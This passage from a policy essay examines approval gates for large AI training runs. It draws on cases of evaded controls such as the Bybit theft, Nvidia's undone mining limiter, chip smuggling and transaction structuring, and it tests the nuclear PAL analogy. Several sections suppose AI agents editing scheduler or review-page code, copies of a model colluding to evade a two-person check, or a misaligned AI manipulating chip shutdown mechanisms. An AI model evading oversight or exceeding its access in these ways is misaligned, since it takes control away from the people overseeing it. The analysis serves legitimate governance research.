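The signers had another chance to notice, because each approval also went through a signing device called a hardware wallet. An analyst at the blockchain company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved without checking the full details on it. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* (2025) advised signers to verify the raw transaction data as well as the display. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because few people can read raw transaction data and anyone who signs several times a day will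 be tempted to skip the check.

A scheduler's reviewers could be deceived in almost the same way. They would probably read run requests on a web page, which an intruder or an AI agent might be able to edit. Signing devices with their own screens would help reviewers check the compute cap and the submitter's name, which are short and readable, but would help much less with the hash of the code, which a person can't interpret. To check the hash, each reviewer would need software from a different supplier to fetch the code and recompute its hash.

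With chips that need a licence, the deception would happen earlier, when somebody at the licensing authority approved the licences. The chip would then verify a valid signature and run.

Safe{Wallet}'s maker rebuilt its infrastructure and resumed service in stages. Other cryptocurrency companies moved towards monitoring transactions as they happen and using approvals that don't depend on a single display. Communications of the ACM reported that investigators had recovered or frozen $40 million, less than 3 per cent of the stolen money.

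Training runs leave more time to correct a mistake than Bybit had. When the scheduler starts a job, it could send every keyholder an exact copy of the request it received, through a channel separate from the approval page. A keyholder who didn't recognise the request would have hours to stop an eight-hour run, while Bybit had less than three minutes.

### A lock that its maker undid

In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, Nvidia built a limiter into its new GeForce RTX 3060. The limiter halved the card's Ethereum mining speed so that more cards would be left for gamers (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). It is a rare example of a manufacturer restricting what people may compute on chips they own, though it was not an approval gate, since nobody could authorize an owner to mine faster. It relied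 on a check between the card's driver (the software that lets a computer use it), its firmware and the chip itself.

Nvidia's RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February with a limit on cryptomining. By 16 March, Nvidia had published a test driver that removed the limit. The company told TechRadar, in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and lifted the limit only in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* called the limiter "almost irrelevant" from then on.

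Nvidia put a revised mining limiter on graphics cards it released from May 2021. The limiter worked, at least partly, until May 2022, when the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed it completely. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limiter was no longer needed. A lock that holds for a year can be worth having if the problem goes away soon afterwards, but there is no reason to expect that of AI training.

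The same accident could easily happen with chips that need a licence. Firmware engineers need a version without the lock for testing, and if a validly signed copy leaked, it would unlock every chip that accepted it. Owners could then keep that version by declining later updates, as Petrie warned in 2024. Manufacturers could guard against this by signing test versions with a separate key that only chips in their laboratories accept.

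A scheduler is easier to repair. A company that accidentally installs a version without the approval check can replace it on all its machines the same day, because no one outside the company has a copy that would also need replacing. This assumes the company wants the check to work. If a regulator imposed the check, the company might be slow to notice the mistake.

### Chips that went elsewhere

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. An export licence controls a shipment, but it does not physically stop anyone from moving a chip out of a third country after it has legally arrived there.

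In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) asked Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology how chips get to China. Feldgoise blamed two features of the trade. American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, so American police have little chance to intercept them. The chips may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave senators a similar explanation on 3 December 2026, blaming "our customers' customers' customer", according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026).

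Tavenner cites "one estimate" that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers, but does not name its source. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares two published estimates that come close, its own and one from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology.

| Estimate for 2024 and 2025 | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
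|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

CSET's figure could be either Epoch AI's count of chips or ChinaTalk's count of H100-equivalents. The difference is small compared with the width of the ranges, which run from about 200,000 to more than a million.

Epoch AI estimated its figures in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent. The low end implies a total eight times as large as the high end.

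Some of the evidence of chip smuggling comes from comparing two sets of records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, but that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company. The Justice Department is still investigating. Trade statistics show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

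A buyer can also leave the chips where they are and use them over the internet. Wright (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* that Chinese companies have done this through data centres in Southeast Asia, and that the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop it in November 2026. Epoch AI's estimates, published in April, exclude rented computing because export rules generally allowed it at the time.

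A company's scheduler cannot stop an employee, or an AI agent with a company credit card, from renting chips from a cloud provider and training there. To find the run, the company would have to check its spending and look for copies of its models and data being transferred outside the company.

Chips that need a licence to run would deal with smuggling much better, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its last licence ran out. But they would not prevent someone from renting a licensed chip in a permitted country.

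For now, the countermeasures concern location. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed five ways of checking where a chip is, and found that only physical inspection and timed signals were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. With timed signals, a trusted server contacts the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so

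greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET would still use inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

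Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. It seems closest to what CSET calls inventory management tools, which CSET found insufficiently secure. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. According to Newsroom America, Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. The export licence would then act as a gate on the chip itself.

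Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements and found that they deal mainly with what happens inside monitored data centres, and less with new chips that never reach one or old chips that nobody has declared.

### Activity split to stay under a threshold

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. In 2012, Dennis Hastert's bank asked him about a series of $50,000 withdrawals. Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, was using the money to pay someone to keep quiet about past misconduct. He then began withdrawing less than $10,000 at a time, taking out about $952,000 by the end of 2014. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to evading the reporting requirement.

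Hastert could have legally withdrawn all of the money, which was his own, if he had let the bank file its reports. In 1986, Congress made it a crime in itself to split transactions to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring. Banks also add together a customer's cash transactions on the same day and report suspicious patterns below the reporting limit.

Ansari compares structuring to splitting a training run among several cloud providers. Until recently, a large run would have been hard to split this way because its chips had to exchange results at every step over very fast connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, described a method in which separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and combine their results only occasionally. The finished models performed about as well as conventionally trained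 ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one of these models, with 12 billion parameters, was trained across four US regions.

Google's aim was reliability. The team calculated that with 2.4 million chips, assuming each fails about once a year, a single synchronised run would spend 40 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 per cent for a run split into 16 groups. Honest developers will therefore have good reasons to spread training across sites, so an investigator can't treat this as a sign of guilt.

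Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates from simulations that spreading a training run over many small sites would cost about three times as much as training in one place, which would deter some developers but not a rich one. The estimate extrapolates from smaller experiments, and the cost may fall as the methods improve.

A scheduler that adds up the computing used for each model catches a run split into successive jobs, but not one split between two companies' clusters, because neither scheduler has the other's total. Clusters that train one model together must exchange results, so cutting off a cluster's outside connections during training, as OpenAI did with internet access, would keep it from joining such a run.

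Licences for chip time have no threshold to stay under. A thousand small jobs use as many licences as one large job of the same total length, and a method that took three times as much chip time would need about three times as many. The signed receipts from guarantee processors could in principle be used to total a run's computing across any number of sites, as long as every chip in the run had such a processor.

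Researchers propose countermeasures much like those banks use. Ansari describes a plan in which cloud providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would catch a customer who splits work into many jobs with one provider, but providers would have to share their counts to catch one who uses several. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers, and would require clusters to be registered based on their memory as well as their speed. No law yet makes it an offence to split a training run, and such an offence would have to depend on intent, as the offence of structuring does.

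### Cases that stay out of the record

These cases all became public because the evasion left evidence. The theft from Bybit appeared on a public ledger, owners of the RTX 3060 could measure how fast their cards mined, and Hastert's bank had a record of every withdrawal. A disguised training run might leave no such evidence. If a compromised page altered the request that reviewers signed, and the resulting model stayed inside the company, no one would suffer a loss they could notice.

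Attempts that a gate stops are just as hard to count. Epoch AI leaves out smuggling attempts known to have failed, which makes sense for estimating how many chips reached China but makes it impossible to work out how often export controls succeed. Suppose one gate stops 990 of 1,000 attempts and another stops 10 of 20. Ten attempts get through each gate. If outsiders discover three of each ten, both gates have three known failures, even though the first stops 99 per cent of attempts and the second only half.

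The history of evasion therefore shows how gates fail but gives little indication of how often. A company that ran a gate on training could collect better figures by logging every request its scheduler admits or rejects, with the reason for each rejection. It could also send reviewers an occasional request with a deliberate discrepancy and count how many sign it. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the scans of real bags.

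## Does the nuclear precedent carry over to AI training?

The history of other gates gives little idea of how often one on AI training would fail, so supporters often point to nuclear weapons instead. Sastry and colleagues, for instance, cite permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent for chips that start work only when several parties have signed. The argument is that coded locks and two-person crews have controlled nuclear weapons for decades, that some training runs may be dangerous on a similar scale, and that similar controls should therefore work on them. It relies on five conditions that more or less hold for a nuclear weapon:

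1. The controlled act is discrete and recognisable.
2. The lock can sit inside the thing it controls.
3. The approver can tell a right act from a wrong one.
4. The owner accepts the lock.
5. The thing under guard does not work against its guards.

If AI training doesn't meet one of these conditions, an approval gate may still be worth building, but its designers will have to find another way to do what that condition does for nuclear weapons.

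### Uses of the analogy

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that people have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed. Many specialists regret this. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) found the differences more significant than the similarities, mainly because dozens of firms in many countries develop AI. It recommended norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to lock down development.

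*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the analogy. It reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, accepts most of the differences that critics list, but she finds that scholars use the analogy in ways that don't depend on close resemblance. They use it to describe rivalry and deterrence, to learn from plans that failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. She also considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

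This defence does not help much with approval gates. Hatz separates these looser uses from the direct transfer of a policy, which requires close similarity, and copying a lock is a direct transfer. But only the mechanism and its surroundings have to be similar, so AI can differ from nuclear weapons in many ways that do not affect whether a lock works.

### Arming a weapon and starting a run

A nuclear weapon has to be armed before anyone can use it, and arming is easy to distinguish from everything else soldiers routinely do with the weapon. AI training has no similarly distinct step. The same chips train models, run finished ones and simulate the weather, and reinforcement learning can continue indefinitely. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value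 of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, there is no natural point at which a run starts to need permission. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, which draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification, calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)".

Uranium enrichment is a better comparison for AI training than a finished bomb. Sastry and colleagues liken training to enrichment, a long and expensive process that turns a scarce input into something whose danger depends on how far the process goes. Like training, enrichment has no natural boundary, yet governments regulate it by level. Bomb-makers generally want uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but about two-thirds of the work needed to get there is done by 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel, and about nine-tenths by 20 per cent. Inspectors therefore keep accounts of the uranium itself instead of waiting for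 the last step.

Fine-tuning is a more extreme case. The AI agent's job at two in the morning might have added only 0.006 per cent to the computing used to train its starting model. Any threshold would be a convention, even one that counts the starting model's computing. That is good enough for a regulator who wants to review every very large run, but unlike a lock on a bomb, a threshold will always let through some dangerous runs and stop some harmless ones.

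### A lock on the centrifuge

Designers of later PALs put the lock deep inside the weapon, so that a thief who took the weapon took the lock too. Nobody can do the same with an AI model, because a model is a file, so the proposed locks go into the chips used to train it. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. By that comparison, a chip licence is a lock on the centrifuge, which controls the production of models but not the models already produced.

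Sastry and colleagues note that knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one. But someone with moderate expertise could use a published or stolen AI model without repeating the computation that went into training it. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model, and consider this a significant limit on the analogy.

Critics also doubt that governments can control chips as they control uranium. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input that suppliers can reliably withhold, citing the smuggling of Nvidia chips, the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up, and algorithms that need less computing. Sastry and colleagues are more hopeful because few companies make the chips. Each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. Sastry and colleagues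 concede that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for border guards to detect.

Both sides may be right at different times. For now, a few companies could put locks in nearly all new AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, searching for hidden chips will become unworkable first, while monitoring known sites and new production will hold up better. Chip locks would therefore keep working for the largest training runs after they had stopped working for smaller ones.

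### Authenticity and judgement

A missile crew checks whether an order is genuine, whereas someone reviewing a training request has to estimate what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supports approval before training but acknowledges that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it. Governments use computing power as a stand-in for capabilities because they can measure it before training.

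Some invented figures illustrate how much harder the reviewer's task is. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests would produce a dangerous model, and that reviewers refuse 80 per cent of the dangerous requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They will refuse 8 dangerous runs and 99 harmless ones, and approve 2 dangerous runs. Only about one refusal in 13 will be correct. If better evidence halved the rate of mistaken refusals, still only about one in 7 would be correct. A company that calls a refusal a mistake will usually be right, which will make it politically difficult to keep refusing.

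Neither PALs nor any other device tests the American president's decision to use a nuclear weapon. Gibbons compares this sole authority with the position of the heads of AI companies, who can release models that might harm millions, although the harm would come later and through other people's misuse. Gibbons uses the comparison to warn against giving one person so much responsibility. It also shows a limit of PALs as a precedent, since they help people carry out a decision reliably but don't help them make a good one.

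Belfield offers better precedents for deciding whether to approve a training run. Regulators already approve certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches before knowing how they will turn out. The applicant has to show that the risks are low, and the work does not go ahead unless the regulator is convinced.

### Whose lock it is

Permissive action links (PALs) served the government that owned the weapons by restraining its soldiers, its allies and possible thieves. Even so, the Joint Chiefs objected to them, the US Navy largely went without them, and Britain did not put them on its submarines. No government in these cases let a rival hold the code to its weapons.

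A company that puts a gate on its own scheduler is in much the same position as the American government, because it is restraining its own staff and software. A regulator's gate restrains the owner. A gate under a treaty would restrain a state on behalf of its rival, and the nuclear record is discouraging even about sharing the technology. Hatz summarises Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Hatz relates this finding to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A government that received a lock from a rival would want to take it apart to look for a backdoor, and would learn how to defeat it in the process.

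Owners may accept a lock if it comes with access to something they want. Belfield suggests that only companies that submit to oversight should be able to accumulate the newest chips. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while keeping access to civil nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases its proposed "pause button" for AI on this bargain, with licensing logs and auditable receipts for computing. It concedes that the NPT has been hard to enforce against some states, such as North Korea.

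### A guarded system that writes code

Unlike a warhead, an AI system could affect the controls placed on it. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and that code could come to include the scheduler that checks signatures and the page where reviewers read requests. Sastry and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system might use a mechanism for switching off chips remotely to disable or manipulate computing infrastructure.

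The comparison with PALs is weakest when an AI agent has access to the cluster, because the agent is more like a member of a missile crew than a warhead. The two-person rule is therefore the closer precedent. But pairing works poorly with AI, because if one copy of a model would try to evade the gate, another copy probably would too.

The agents that an approval gate must stop also improve. Each training run that the reviewers approve may produce a model that is better than the last at getting around the gate. The gate's success against this year's agents is therefore only weak evidence that it will stop next year's.

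Companies can reduce the danger by keeping the gate's code short. A program that compares hashes, counts signatures and starts jobs could be short enough for two engineers to read in full, even at a company where nobody reads most of the code. Agents would not have permission to change it, though they could still try to persuade a reviewer to sign.

### The cost of waiting

A delay in approval matters less for AI training than for a nuclear launch. A nuclear attack can kill vast numbers of people in half an hour, so an unlock code that arrives an hour late may come after the weapon has been destroyed. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the most capable models took months to train, and that only a few companies could train them and did so once or twice a year, after a lot of planning. Waiting a day for a signature would add little to that schedule.

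Unlike a launched missile, a training run can be stopped, so reviewers can start cautiously by approving it for a short, renewable period. A mistaken refusal also does less harm than in the nuclear case, because the company can gather more evidence and resume from the last saved copy of the model.

Waiting for approval still puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors don't wait. Suppose two companies each take 110 days to produce a major model, and one of them spends another ten days getting each model approved. That company will fall about 30 days further behind every year. If both have to wait, neither falls behind the other, though both may fall behind a company abroad.

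How much a government would mind such a delay depends partly on whether the value of AI rises gradually, as AI Frontiers argues. If it does, a ten-day delay sets progress back by roughly ten days. That is a good argument for gates, although AI Frontiers makes the point in arguing against nuclear-style controls. But AI Frontiers also allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. A short delay could then decide the outcome, and governments would regard an approval gate much as the Joint Chiefs regarded PALs. Those who expect such a breakthrough therefore have the most reason to refuse a gate that binds only themselves, though they also have the most reason to want one that binds everyone.

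### A company, a regulator and two rivals

The five conditions hold to different degrees depending on who runs the gate and whom it restrains.

| Condition | One company | National regulator | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the run | Every job on the cluster passes through the scheduler | Practical for large runs | Practical for very large runs at known sites |
| Placing the lock | In the scheduler and around saved models | In the company's scheduler, with one key held outside | In chips or sites that both sides trust |
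| Judging the request | Well informed but not independent | Independent but short of experts | Each side may suspect the other's motives |
| Accepting the lock | As long as managers want it | Because the law requires it | Only if the rival accepts the same |
| Keeping AI away from the lock | Hard, since agents use the same systems | Easier for the outside key | Depends on companies in both countries |

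A single company governing itself should use a gate for large runs and for any run that starts from one of its most capable models, and records for small experiments. The gate matters most for AI agents, which an audit may not deter. It won't restrain the chief executive, who can order engineers to remove it, just as a PAL doesn't restrain the president. Outsiders can learn of the removal only if the log's hashes are kept outside the company's control. A gate in a company's own scheduler is a form of domestic governance, which LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of a podcast on nuclear risk.

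Belfield would first require companies to notify the government of their largest runs, then make risk assessments mandatory, and eventually require approval for particular runs. Such approval could work entirely through the law, as it does for a rocket launch. That may well be enough for a company, which has managers and money and can expect to be punished, but it isn't enough for the company's AI agents. A national regulator could therefore require every large developer to keep an approval gate. The regulator could hold a key itself for the few runs above a high threshold and rely on records for the rest.

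The regulator would also have to look for unreported runs. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditors learn only that it is in use. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the whole scheme would be much weaker if the most capable models stopped needing ever more computing power.

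**A treaty between rivals.** Records suit a treaty between rivals best, at least at first. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked each other's compliance with satellites, and under some treaties also with declarations and inspections. Baker finds that the strongest system for each main type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although these systems have faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design, much as an auditor can use a hash to check a file without reading it.

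Baker's history includes one approval gate, in the nuclear deal with Iran. The Iranian government needed approval from the United Nations Security Council, mostly through a commission, for a wide range of nuclear-related imports and other dealings abroad. The deal is poor evidence that two equal states would give each other a veto, because it restrained only one state, which accepted the gate in return for economic relief, and it later collapsed.

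Four of the eight draft AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include approval by an authority before training, and seven include on-site inspectors. Where the equipment and keys came from would matter a great deal. According to a study that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. A training gate with American chips and keys would invite the same objection.

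A more promising arrangement would have each government run an approval gate for its own companies' training runs and let the other government inspect the logs and sites. Neither could veto the other's runs, but each would have evidence that somebody had approved them. Inspections could start with the few largest clusters. International nuclear safeguards similarly started with research reactors and took decades to reach undeclared facilities.
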